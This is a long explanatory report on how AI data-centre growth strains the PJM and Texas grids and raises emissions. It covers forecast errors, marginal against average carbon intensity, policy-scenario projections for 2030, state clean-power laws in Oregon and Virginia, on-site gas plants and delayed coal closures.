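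PJM's cap on auction prices does not directly explain the gap either. In July, about 1,280 MW of the capacity offered went unsold. If PJM had bought all of it, the region would still have been more than 5,500 MW short. The cap may do more harm over time, as PJM warns, by discouraging investment in new plants.

Dominion's zone had 68% of PJM's large-load demand in July 2025, but PJM expects that share to fall to 36% in 2030 because data centres are spreading to other parts of the region. This may put less pressure on Northern Virginia's lines than a single cluster would have, but it does not reduce the total generation that PJM needs.

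Shortages could become severe if demand keeps growing and supply does not catch up. The Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility regulator, commissioned the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics to model what might happen. DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* that, in the worst case, customers somewhere in PJM would lose power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the standard of one day in ten years. This scenario is extreme, and PJM would almost certainly restrict large customers before letting it happen. According to a post on the industry site Energy Central, the US Department of Energy granted PJM's request to curtail data centres and other large users in May 2026.

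### Why the forecasts are unreliable

PJM's shortfalls depend on forecasts of demand two years ahead. Utilities turn developers' requests into demand estimates, which they send to PJM. The duplicate applications, oversized requests and gradual installation of servers described earlier can make these estimates far too high.

Suppose a company plans one campus of 1 GW and applies to three utilities. If each utility includes the project in its forecast, together they prepare for 3 GW. The company builds one campus, which uses at most 70% of its connection even when full. After two years, the company has installed half the servers, so demand is 350 MW, less than an eighth of the forecast.

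ERCOT has the largest queue of large customers asking to connect to any grid. The queue passed 200 GW in late 2025, more than twice Texas's record demand. It shows that many developers are interested in Texas, but it is nearly useless as a forecast of demand.

PJM has tried to correct for these errors. According to a February presentation (PJM, 2026), its planners assume that a site will use 70% of the capacity it requests unless the utility can support a different figure. They also compare the total with national projections and look for double counting. PJM's *Board decisional letter on critical issue fast path* (2026) calls for a registry of large loads, to which local utilities would have to supply information. A registry could expose some duplicate applications within PJM, but a developer could still apply in both PJM and Texas.

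In January 2026, PJM cut its demand forecast for the summer of 2028 by 4.4 GW and for 2027 by about 4 GW, partly because of stricter checks on planned data centres and partly because of new forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy. Utility Dive reported that the change reduced the shortfall for 2027/28 from about 6.5 GW to 2.6 GW. The same update raised the longer-term forecast, to a summer peak of about 222 GW by 2036. According to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*, PJM's executives had been warning that the utilities' figures were irrationally high, but they still expected peak demand to grow by 17% by 2030.

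A larger revision followed in the autumn. PJM had planned a special "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW of extra capacity to close the gap. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later in November, state consumer advocates and the market's independent monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going ahead as planned would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions.

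Some utilities may also benefit from a high forecast. The R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* notes that utilities that no longer own power plants have used the auction results to argue that states should let them build plants again. This is a good reason for PJM to check utilities' figures independently, though it does not show that any utility inflated them.

Forecasts can also be too low. PJM forecast 7.7 GW of large load for July 2025, but the large loads for which it has measurements drew about 8.2 GW at that month's peak, even though this total leaves out a few zones that have no data. Dominion's zone was 12% above its forecast. These figures cover one month, and most of the buildings already existed when PJM made the forecast. Forecasts for 2030 depend much more on campuses that nobody has started to build.

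The size of the possible forecast error matters more than its direction. In *Planning*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, PJM projected that data centres could add up to about 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030. An error of less than a quarter of that figure would equal the whole July shortfall. If PJM plans for too much demand, customers may pay for plants they do not need, and if it plans for too little, the region cannot quickly add more.

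### Do new power plants follow data centres?

Shortages might be temporary if generation tended to grow wherever data centres did. In Ma's county study, the main estimate is 3.0 MW of new capacity for a 2.7-fold rise in data-centre floor area (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5 MW). The estimate falls to 2.0 MW when Ma limits the influence of extreme values such as Loudoun County. Both figures are small next to the demand of a single large data centre, which can be hundreds of megawatts.

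The estimate also varies widely by region. It is 4.8 MW in the West but −0.8 MW in the Northeast, where counties with growing data centres added less capacity than otherwise expected. Ma suggests that scarce land and difficult permits hold back new plants in the Northeast, and that renewable resources help in western states such as Oregon and Washington. Ma finds no statistically significant effect in the Midwest or the South. The US Census includes both Virginia and Texas in the South, so the study provides no clear evidence that local generation has followed data centres in the two states where they matter most.

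Ma also argues that new plants arrive about three years after a county's first data centre. That is a reasonable guess at how long a power plant takes to build, but the study's evidence for the delay is weak. The estimate for the third year is 1,620 MW of new capacity, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −282 to 3,522 MW, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no increase. The estimate is also implausibly large, since the average county in the study added only 9 MW a year.

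Even a firm link would not show whether supply keeps up with demand, because Ma has no data on plant closures or the electricity that counties imported. If a county gained a 200 MW gas plant and lost a 500 MW coal plant in the same year, the study would record only the gain.

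## Where can grids get cleaner fast enough to offset AI's growth?

A data centre's emissions from electricity depend on two quantities:

emissions = electricity used × carbon intensity

AI's growth raises electricity use, and cleaner power plants lower the carbon intensity of that electricity. A data centre's emissions depend heavily on its location. Xie and colleagues cite carbon intensities of about 7 g/kWh in Sweden, 43 in France and 554 in Poland, from the European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emission intensity of electricity generation, country level*. At those intensities, a 1 GW campus that uses 7 TWh a year would account for about 0.05 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 equivalent a year in Sweden, 0.3 Mt in France and 3.9 Mt in Poland.

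The agency divides the emissions of a country's public power plants by all the electricity the country generates. This leaves out imports, so the result can understate the carbon intensity of the electricity used in a country that imports a lot of coal power. National figures also hide differences within large countries. Across the regions of the American grid, carbon intensity ranges from 110 to 514 g/kWh.

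### Why a clean average is not enough

Marginal emissions, those that extra demand causes, can be high even on a clean grid. Suppose a grid gets 90% of its electricity from nuclear and hydropower plants with almost no emissions, and 10% from gas plants that emit 450 g/kWh. Its average is 45 g/kWh, close to France's. If only the gas plants can increase their output, the campus's marginal emissions will be about 3.2 Mt a year, ten times the amount calculated from the average.

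Marginal emissions are typically 400 to 600 g/kWh on grids that run mainly on gas and 700 to 900 g/kWh on those that run mainly on coal, according to Huang and colleagues. They can vary by a factor of two to four between seasons, or even from one hour to the next. Around midday in early March 2026, solar farms supplied about 60% of California's electricity, and the grid's average emissions fell to roughly 60 g/kWh. Extra demand at such times may cause hardly any emissions, because solar farms can often produce more than the grid can absorb. But a data centre that runs around the clock also draws power after sunset, when gas plants supply much more of the load.

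Electricity trade makes marginal emissions harder to see. Sweden and France usually export electricity, so a new campus in either country may use hydropower or nuclear power that would otherwise have gone abroad. A gas or coal plant in a neighbouring country may then run more to replace it, and the extra emissions would appear in that country's figures rather than in Sweden's or France's. Huang and colleagues, however, regard extra supply in the Nordic countries as low in carbon, unlike in parts of western and southern Europe, where gas plants usually meet additional demand.

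Nobody can observe which power plants respond to one new customer, so researchers estimate it with models of the grid. Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, tested how well marginal emissions figures predict the effect of a large data centre. They added a constant 200 MW load to a model of the western US grid at 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of place and hour. The total increase in emissions was 14% larger than the marginal figures predicted, a fairly small error for a load of that size.

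The method works less well for load changes as large as a gigawatt. In PJM, a single marginal figure misstates the effect of a 1 GW change in data-centre load in 60 to 83% of hours, according to *One number per hour is not enough* (2026). This is probably because the next plant in line can't supply a full gigawatt, so several plants with different fuels have to respond. An increase and a decrease of the same size can also affect different plants.

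### How new power plants change the estimate

Marginal figures like these are based on a fixed set of power plants. But a campus may operate for decades, and its demand influences which plants utilities build and close. Long-run emissions from that demand can be lower than the short-run figures if the new plants are wind and solar farms, or higher if the extra demand keeps coal plants open longer.

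Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, compared two cases for the United States. They divided the country into 16 regions and added 10 to 150 GW of constant new load. In one case, only plants that existed in 2024 could supply the new load. In the other, the model could build whatever was cheapest under current policy.

In both cases the electricity for the new load was more carbon-intensive than the existing grid's average, but allowing the model to add new plants reduced that carbon intensity by up to 24%. To serve 25 GW of load, the model added 11.3 GW of solar, 7.5 GW of gas and 0.3 GW of wind. Beyond 50 GW, it added mainly gas. New gas plants still lowered emissions compared with the first case, because they are more efficient than the old coal and gas plants that would otherwise have run more.

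Under developers' plans, data centres would add about 13 GW of demand by 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. Johnson and colleagues find that, without new power plants, this would raise the region's emissions by about 70 Mt a year. If developers instead chose sites according to how much load each region's existing plants could take, the South Atlantic would get less than 4 GW and its emissions would rise by about 10 Mt a year.

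Emissions differ by more than load because the larger load makes the region rely heavily on its old plants. A constant 13 GW load uses about 114 TWh a year, of which local plants would supply roughly 85 TWh. Emitting 70 Mt to generate that 85 TWh works out to about 820 g/kWh, which is typical of coal. The 70 Mt excludes emissions from the other 29 TWh, which the model counts in the regions that export the electricity. The scenario is deliberately extreme, since utilities will certainly build some new plants by 2030, but it shows how far a region's average emissions per kWh can understate the effect of a sudden large load.

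The worldwide outlook is less bleak. Huang and colleagues report an IEA projection in which renewables meet 45% of the growth in data centres' demand through 2035, gas 25% and nuclear power 20%. This mix would be much cleaner than today's world average of about 470 g/kWh. However, the projected shares depend on how the IEA assigns new plants to customers. A data centre's demand still causes emissions if it is supplied by a wind farm that would otherwise have replaced a coal plant.

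### The break-even decline

For a whole region, the basic equation gives a simple test of whether the grid is getting cleaner fast enough. Suppose AI data centres' electricity use grows g-fold while carbon intensity falls by a fraction d. Then:

new emissions = old emissions × g × (1 − d)

Emissions stay level if g × (1 − d) = 1, so the break-even decline is:

d = 1 − 1/g

If demand doubles, carbon intensity has to halve. Fivefold growth requires a fall of 80%, and tenfold growth a fall of 90%.

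Few grids have become cleaner fast enough to offset growth as rapid as AI's. The carbon intensity of the United Kingdom's grid fell by 70% in a decade, from 419 to 124 g/kWh, as coal plants closed and renewable generation more than doubled. That would offset a roughly 3.4-fold increase in electricity use over ten years. India's carbon intensity fell by only 9% over a similar period, from 779 to 710 g/kWh, which would offset an increase of about 10%.

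Xie and colleagues project AI electricity use and emissions from 2024 to 2030, assuming countries keep to the policies already in force. Dividing the growth in emissions by the growth in demand gives the change in carbon intensity to compare with the break-even decline.

| Place | Growth in AI electricity use | Fall in intensity needed | Projected fall | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
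| Oregon | Nearly 2-fold | About 50% | About 75% | Down by about half |
| Singapore | 1.58-fold | 37% | 20% | Up 27% |
| Netherlands | 1.67-fold | 40% | 29% | Up 19% |
| United States | 4.7-fold | 79% | 24% | Up 3.5-fold |
| Malaysia | 8.1-fold | 88% | 21% | Up 6.4-fold |
| India | 9.7-fold | 90% | 23% | Up 7.5-fold |
| United Kingdom | 28-fold | 96% | 25% | Up 21-fold |

Apart from Oregon, these places have similar projected falls in carbon intensity, between 20% and 29%, but their growth in demand ranges from 1.58-fold to 28-fold. The Netherlands comes close to keeping emissions level mainly because its AI sector is growing slowly. The carbon intensity of Malaysia's grid would have to fall about four times as much as projected to do the same.

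The test can mislead where there was little AI computing at the start, because the break-even decline is then close to 100%. The increase in tonnes is a more useful measure in these places. The United Kingdom has the largest gap in the table, but its AI sites used only about 0.3 TWh in 2024. In 2030 they would use 8.1 TWh and emit 0.7 Mt, at 86 g/kWh. China's would use about twice as much electricity, at 461 g/kWh, and emit ten times as much, 7.0 Mt. In Louisiana, AI data centres would go from using almost no electricity to using 18.0 TWh and emitting 4.9 Mt.

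A region's total emissions can also fall while those of its AI data centres rise. For example, a grid might supply 100 TWh a year, including 2 TWh for AI. If AI's use grows tenfold and all other demand stays the same, the total rises to 118 TWh, and the grid needs to cut its carbon intensity by only about 15% to keep total emissions level. If it cuts carbon intensity by 25%, AI's emissions rise to 7.5 times their original level, but the grid's total emissions fall by 11.5%. Without the extra AI demand they would have fallen by 25%, so AI's growth cancels more than half of the reduction.

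### World totals under three policies

Xie and colleagues estimate that AI data centres worldwide emitted 20.4 Mt in 2024. Under current policies, the total reaches 68.7 Mt in 2030, including 50.1 Mt from the United States. Electricity use grows about 4.4-fold over the same period, to roughly 250 TWh. The carbon intensity of that electricity would have to fall by 77% to keep emissions level, but it falls by about 23%.

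The study's policy scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors that uses them to study climate risk. The Current Policies scenario includes only policies that governments have already implemented (NGFS, 2025). A second scenario adds everything countries have pledged under the Paris climate agreement, including pledges not yet backed by effective policies. The third follows a path to net-zero emissions by 2050.

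| Scenario | AI data centres' emissions in 2030 | Regions where they do not rise, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 68.7 Mt | 6 |
| Pledges kept | 53.6 Mt | 17 |
| Net zero by 2050 | 48.3 Mt | 32 |

Of the 80 regions, which are countries and American states, six avoid an increase in AI's emissions under current policies, and they have less than 3% of projected AI capacity. In Oregon, Wyoming and Utah, emissions fall because AI grows moderately while the grid gets cleaner. Even on the net-zero path, AI's worldwide emissions in 2030 are about 2.4 times those of 2024. The average carbon intensity of electricity falls by about 46% on that path, roughly twice as much as under current policies, but offsetting AI's growth would require a 77% fall.

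These tonnages are small for the power sector. Power plants worldwide emitted about 13.8 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2024, so 68.7 Mt would be about 0.5% of that. The IEA projects a 2% share for data centres of all kinds in 2035, which is still modest. The increase matters most to the places that host the computing and to companies that have promised to cut their emissions.

### What the projections leave out

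Xie and colleagues estimate a range of 60.8 to 73.9 Mt for 2030 under current policies. They ran the calculation 5,000 times with different assumptions about how many projects developers complete, when the sites open, how quickly they fill with servers and how much of their capacity they use. They kept each grid's carbon intensity fixed, so the range reflects only uncertainty about electricity use.

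Each place's future intensity is its measured 2024 intensity multiplied by the median change projected by three large models of the economy, energy system and climate. The published range therefore doesn't include disagreement among the models. The gap between the current-policy and net-zero totals is about 20 Mt, wider than the whole 13 Mt range, so uncertainty about grids could easily matter as much as uncertainty about data centres.

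The policy assumptions are also somewhat out of date, because the NGFS scenarios include countries' climate commitments only up to March 2024. The United States has since cut back support for wind and solar power through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. The projected 24% fall in American intensity may therefore be too optimistic, and nearly three-quarters of the world total depends on it.

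Another weakness is that the grids in these scenarios do not respond to AI's demand. Xie and colleagues assign the grid's average carbon intensity to any power a site does not generate itself, and that average follows the same path however many campuses open. But a utility might build more gas plants to serve the new load, or a large customer might pay for wind farms that nobody else would have financed. The South Atlantic results suggest that ignoring this response could understate emissions considerably in a fast-growing region that lacks spare clean power.

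The totals also leave out emissions from making servers and buildings, and from producing and transporting fuel, such as methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. They don't reflect the clean-power contracts companies use to lower their reported emissions.

### Why other studies get different totals

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates current emissions from 403 very large American data centres, whether or not they run AI. It assumes that each site draws on every power plant in its grid area in proportion to the plant's output, so a plant that generates 10% of the area's electricity supplies 10% of the site's demand. This average method gives little indication of how emissions would change if a data centre opened or closed.

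*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) uses forecasts of how many advanced AI chips the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package to estimate how many servers the chips would go into and how much power these would draw in the United States. Its often-quoted emissions figure of 24 to 44 Mt is a yearly average for 2024 to 2030, not a forecast for 2030.

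| Study | What it counts | Electricity a year | Emissions a year | Implied intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 large US sites, 2024–25 | 82 TWh | 45 Mt | 545 g/kWh |
| Xie and colleagues | US AI data centres, 2024 | 38 TWh | 14.2 Mt | 374 g/kWh |
| Xie and colleagues | US AI data centres, 2030 | 177 TWh | 50.1 Mt | 283 g/kWh |
| Xiao and colleagues | US AI servers, average for 2024–30, middle case | 174 TWh | 26.8 Mt | 154 g/kWh |

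Guidi and colleagues' total for today is high partly because it includes ordinary cloud computing. Their carbon intensity figures also look too high. They give 535 g/kWh for PJM, although by their own figures it gets only 14% of its electricity from coal and 46% from gas, with most of the rest from nuclear plants. At typical emission rates of about 1,000 g/kWh for coal and 420 for gas, that mix would produce roughly 330 g/kWh. The published figure is close to the average for PJM's fossil plants alone. At the national average of 370 g/kWh, the 82 TWh would account for about 30 Mt instead of 45.

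The projections by Xiao and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues give similar emissions for different reasons. If the American emissions in Xie and colleagues' estimates rise steadily from 14.2 to 50.1 Mt a year, they average about 32 Mt, within Xiao and colleagues' range of 24 to 44 Mt. However, Xiao and colleagues' middle case has about 60% more electricity use over the period and a much cleaner grid. They assumed that the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that expanded support for clean energy, would continue to apply, and they treated on-site emissions as negligible. If demand were as high as Xiao and colleagues project and power as dirty as Xie and colleagues project, emissions would be far above either central estimate.

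### Does growth or location matter more?

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) finds that growth accounts for about 97% of the projected rise in US data centres' carbon emissions from 2024 to 2030, and changes in location for only 3%. The study covers 5,105 data centre campuses of all kinds, including those that developers have only announced.

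The researchers gave each of 13 electricity regions a fixed marginal emission rate, based on conditions in 2023. They then separated the effect of greater electricity use from that of a change in the regions' shares:

- scale effect = growth in total electricity use × the emission rate at the average of the old and new shares
- location effect = average of the old and new electricity use × the change in emission rate caused by the shift in shares

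Suppose data centres use 10 TWh, split equally between a region that emits 400 g/kWh and one that emits 600 g/kWh. Their emissions are 5 Mt. If total use then grows to 50 TWh and the dirtier region's share rises to 60%, emissions increase by 21 Mt to 26 Mt. The scale effect is 40 TWh × 510 g/kWh, or 20.4 Mt, and the location effect is 30 TWh × 20 g/kWh, or 0.6 Mt. Growth accounts for 97% of the increase, even though a tenth of the load has shifted to a region that emits 50% more per kWh.

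The study's absolute projections are much less reliable than the split. If developers built everything they have announced, American data centres would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, which Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues call an outer bound. They also say that emissions would rise 61-fold from 2024. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 230 TWh for 2025, because electricity use would then grow only about ninefold and the emission rates do not change. The split could still be about right if the projects that go ahead are spread across the country much like those announced.

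Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to influence where data centres are built would do little to reduce total emissions. Their calculation does not fully support this, because it compares developers' planned locations with existing ones, and the two happen to be similarly carbon-intensive. A policy that moved data centres to places with much cleaner grids could have a larger effect than the change developers are already planning.

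In a model by Xiao and colleagues, putting AI servers in the best quarter of American locations cut carbon emissions by 49%, while putting them in the worst quarter raised emissions by 90%. The best pattern would be very hard to achieve because Texas alone might need to supply another 74 to 178 TWh for AI, compared with the 139 TWh it currently generates from all renewable sources. If its wind and solar farms could not grow that much, gas plants would supply part of the load and much of the benefit would disappear.

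The studies also disagree because one uses marginal emissions and the other uses averages. Average intensity varies greatly between regions, so moving from a coal-heavy region to one with plenty of wind power appears to cut emissions a lot. Marginal rates vary less, from 0.41 to 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour across the 13 regions, because fossil plants respond to extra demand in nearly all of them. By that measure, moving from the worst region to the best would cut emissions by at most about 39%. Location therefore still matters in the short run, but less than the averages suggest. Larger cuts depend on whether the region can build clean power as fast as the data centres arrive.

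### Legal targets in Oregon and Virginia

Growing demand makes it harder for governments to meet clean-power targets set in law. How much harder depends partly on whether the law limits tonnes of emissions or requires a certain share of electricity to be clean.

Oregon's main clean-electricity law, passed in 2021, limits the total emissions of each supplier it covers. Suppliers must cut emissions to 80% below a baseline by 2030 and to zero by 2040. To meet the 2030 target, a supplier whose sales are the same as in the baseline period has to cut its carbon intensity by 80%. If its sales are 50% higher, the cut has to be 1 − 0.2/1.5, or 87%, and if they have doubled, 90%. A growing supplier must therefore find clean power for nearly all of the additional demand as well as for its existing customers.

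This law helps explain why Oregon does so well in Xie and colleagues' projections, but it does not apply to every utility. The act (Oregon Legislature, 2021) sets targets for "retail electricity providers", which it defines as electric companies and electricity service suppliers. InvestigateWest reports that publicly owned and cooperative utilities are exempt. The load of one of them, the Umatilla Electric Cooperative in eastern Oregon, grew by 554% in ten years because of Amazon's data centres, according to Missoula Current.

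An exempt utility may have clean electricity, since the region has a lot of hydropower, but the law would not stop it from buying gas power for a new campus. Xie and colleagues use one average for the whole state, so their projected halving of emissions could be wrong if much of the growth occurs at exempt utilities. The covered utilities may struggle too. In New Project Media's *Oregon needs to ‘figure out’ generation, impact to renewables targets*, state legislator Pam Marsh acknowledged that Oregon had no clear plan for generating the renewable power that data centres would need.

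Virginia's Clean Economy Act of 2020 relies mainly on percentage targets. It requires Dominion to meet a rising percentage of its sales with renewable electricity and to reach 100% carbon-free power by 2045. Until then, emissions can still grow under a percentage target. For example, a utility that sells 100 TWh and must supply 40% of it from renewables needs 40 TWh of renewable electricity, which leaves 60 TWh from other sources. If sales rise to 150 TWh, the renewable requirement rises to 60 TWh, but the remainder rises to 90 TWh. If that remainder comes from fossil plants, the utility can meet its target while its emissions increase by half.

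Huang and colleagues report that, under Dominion's plans, data-centre growth, other demand and limited transmission could lead the utility to postpone closing some fossil plants and build more gas capacity in certain scenarios. The percentage targets for the 2030s may allow this, but a gas plant that opened in 2030 would have only 15 years before the 2045 deadline, about half its normal working life. The utility would then have to close it early or persuade regulators that the grid still needed it.

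## What happens when fossil plants are built or kept open for data centres?

Dominion's gas plants would serve every customer on its grid, but many data-centre developers now plan their own gas plants, which would supply their campuses directly rather than through the public grid. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation. Elsewhere, utilities are building gas plants for particular data centres or keeping old coal plants open as demand rises. These plants can raise emissions even while the rest of the grid gets cleaner.

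### Why developers build their own plants

A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to Xie and colleagues, while crews can install some gas turbines within weeks. A data centre earns nothing while it waits for power. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's analysis for the market-research company Cleanview, estimates that an AI data centre brings in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. In 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year.

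Expensive electricity matters little next to such sums. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines are available 85% of the time. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a 1 GW campus that uses 7 TWh a year, the difference is $840 million to $1.1 billion, but the campus could bring in $10 billion to $12 billion. Much of that revenue pays for chips, yet a developer who can open two years earlier still has good reason to accept the bigger electricity bill.

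On-site gas power for data centres looks less economical in Europe, where gas cost about three times as much in 2025 as in the United States. The IEA gives this as a key reason why nearly all on-site gas projects are in the United States.

### The quickest plants tend to be the dirtiest

Burning natural gas releases about 200 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat. A gas plant turns only part of that heat into electricity, so its emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity are roughly 200 g divided by its efficiency.

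A simple-cycle turbine works like a jet engine. Burning gas spins the turbine, which drives a generator, and the hot exhaust escapes. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets much more electricity from the same gas. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, like a ship's engine. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas chemically, without burning it, which avoids most of the nitrogen oxides but not the CO2.

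| Technology | Typical efficiency | CO2 per kWh | How soon a developer can have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 33–40% | 500–600 g | Weeks for small units on trailers |
| Reciprocating engine | 40–47% | 430–500 g | Much sooner than a large turbine |
| Fuel cell running on gas | 50–60% | 330–400 g | Depends on one main maker, with output of about 1 GW a year |
| Combined-cycle plant | 55–60% | 330–360 g | Some buyers wait until the early 2030s for the turbine |

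Thomas reports that the manufacturer GE Vernova says it can install a trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine in 14 days. Only one of the projects he reviewed would use the heavy-duty turbines that utilities normally buy. Other developers are using whatever equipment they can get. Crusoe, which builds campuses for OpenAI, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power-generation product, and plans to use rebuilt Boeing 747 engines at another site.

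Developers choose small generators for reliability as well as speed. If one of twenty small turbines fails, the campus loses a twentieth of its supply, whereas the failure of a single large turbine would cut off all of it. But the resulting fleet is less efficient. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), an analysis by the research group Global Energy Monitor, finds that engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for data centres, compared with 17% in other gas projects around the world.

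### How on-site gas changes a campus's emissions

Many campuses will use both grid power and their own. If b is the share of electricity that comes from on-site plants, the carbon intensity of the campus's supply is:

blended intensity = (1 − b) × grid intensity + b × on-site intensity

Suppose the grid emits 300 g/kWh, the on-site turbines emit 550 g/kWh, and the turbines supply 40% of the campus's electricity. The blended intensity is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 550, or 400 g/kWh. A campus that uses 7 TWh a year would emit 2.8 Mt, compared with 2.1 Mt if it took everything from the grid.

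If the grid's carbon intensity halves to 150 g/kWh, the blended figure falls by only 22%, to 310 g/kWh, because the turbines still emit as much per kWh as before. The extra emissions from on-site power, b × (on-site intensity − grid intensity), grow from 0.7 to 1.1 Mt a year. On-site gas therefore adds the most emissions, relative to grid power, where the grid is getting cleaner quickly.

Texas is the main example in Xie and colleagues' projections. If the state's grid stayed as it is, its AI data centres would emit about 17 Mt in 2030. The expected 42% fall in the grid's carbon intensity would cut this to 10 Mt. But developers have documented plans for 5.3 GW of on-site capacity, more than half of the AI capacity they would add in the state. This would raise the total to 16 Mt, cancelling six of the seven million tonnes saved by the cleaner grid.

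If on-site plants emit 550 to 600 g/kWh, those totals imply that they would supply roughly 30% of the electricity. In Tennessee, on-site gas raises the carbon intensity of AI data centres' electricity from the grid's 330 g/kWh to 512 g/kWh. At the same emission rates, on-site turbines would have to supply at least two-thirds of the electricity there. For the United States as a whole, Xie and colleagues put the on-site share at 20% in 2030.

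The 6 Mt penalty in Texas depends on what would have happened otherwise. Xie and colleagues assume that the grid could have supplied the same campuses at its average emissions intensity. If existing gas plants had met the extra demand instead, at 400 to 600 g/kWh, emissions would have been close to those of the on-site turbines, and the penalty would be small. If the campuses would still have been waiting for a grid connection in 2030, the penalty would be everything the on-site plants emit, about 9 Mt.

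The projections may also slightly understate emissions from on-site power. In Xie and colleagues' 2030 mix, hydrogen fuel cells supply 10% of the on-site electricity and natural gas fuel cells supply none. Yet the largest fuel-cell plant that Thomas lists, 2.45 GW for a campus in New Mexico, was to receive its fuel through a gas pipeline. If the mix counts such projects as hydrogen, emissions will be higher than projected.

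### How much on-site gas will developers build?

Developers have announced far more fossil power for data centres than they are building. Published totals for what has been announced differ by a factor of two, and those for what is under construction differ even more. Martos and Thomas keep one tally. The research company BloombergNEF keeps another, which covers the whole world and appears in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

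| Count | Planned | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martos, August 2026 | 189 GW, including plants under construction | 16.9 GW | Not given |
| Bloomberg Government, March 2026 | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | About 90 GW, including operating plants | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |

Differing definitions explain part of the gap. Thomas counts 1.1 GW of power plants under construction, but 7.8 GW of on-site capacity at campuses where work has begun on any part of the project. An analyst quoted by S&P Global puts 55 GW in the "initial stages of construction", which must include a lot of site clearing. The IEA's satellite images are firmer evidence. Of the 50 GW of planned plants that the IEA could track, 75% showed no sign of work in February 2026, 10% had reached site preparation, and 11% had visible structures.

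Many of these projects will fail. Thomas has said that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached commercial operation, according to an Axios article that Human Progress republished. The rate for data-centre projects could be lower because turbines are scarce, or higher because their customers have so much money.

The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. This would serve only 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand, because a site that relies on its own plants needs spare ones. A gas turbine is available for 85 to 95% of the year, while data-centre operators typically want power for at least 99.999% of it, which allows about five minutes a year without power. A 1 GW campus therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. But a fault in a single gas pipeline could still stop all the turbines, so some sites will also need stored fuel.

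At a load factor of 70% and emissions of 500 g/kWh, the IEA's range implies 28 to 61 Mt of CO2 a year, or 2 to 4% of what the American power sector emitted in 2025.

Much larger estimates assume that developers build everything they have announced. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that all the announced US plants would add the equivalent of 10% of the power sector's 2025 emissions. It also puts their total emissions at 345 Mt a year, or 23% of the sector's 2025 emissions. The 10% figure probably subtracts what the grid would have emitted to supply the same electricity.

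*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) counts 99 proposed plants totalling 126 GW, which would emit 318 Mt a year if they ran at 60% of capacity. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, estimates 662 million tons of greenhouse gases from 143 GW, according to Argus Media. That is about what the plants would emit if they ran at full power all year, but plants with spare turbines would not run that way.

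None of these totals is a realistic forecast for 2030. At 60% of capacity, 126 GW would generate about 660 TWh a year, more than two-thirds of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. But a few projects could substantially change one state's emissions. Day and Chediak report, from regulatory filings, that two planned plants in West Texas, one for Amazon and one for Microsoft, could together emit up to 45 Mt a year. That is nearly three times what Xie and colleagues project for all AI data centres in Texas. Such filings usually give the most a plant could emit, so actual emissions would probably be lower.

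### Coal plants that stay open

American utilities closed 2.6 GW of coal plants in 2025, the least since 2010, although they had planned to close 8.5 GW. They postponed 4.8 GW of the planned closures and cancelled another 1.1 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026).

Federal orders account for many of the delays in closing plants. The Department of Energy used emergency powers to keep about 3.2 GW of coal units available, saying the grid needed them for reliability. These plants have not run much. *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026) reports that two of the six plants under such orders generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026 and that a third was later offline for repairs.

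Coal generation nevertheless rose by 13% in 2025, mostly because other coal plants ran more. *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* (Bittle, 2026) reports that nearly every state outside the West burned more coal for power, and that Virginia almost doubled its coal generation, though from a low base. Emissions from the American power sector rose by 4%, or 58 Mt, according to the EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026).

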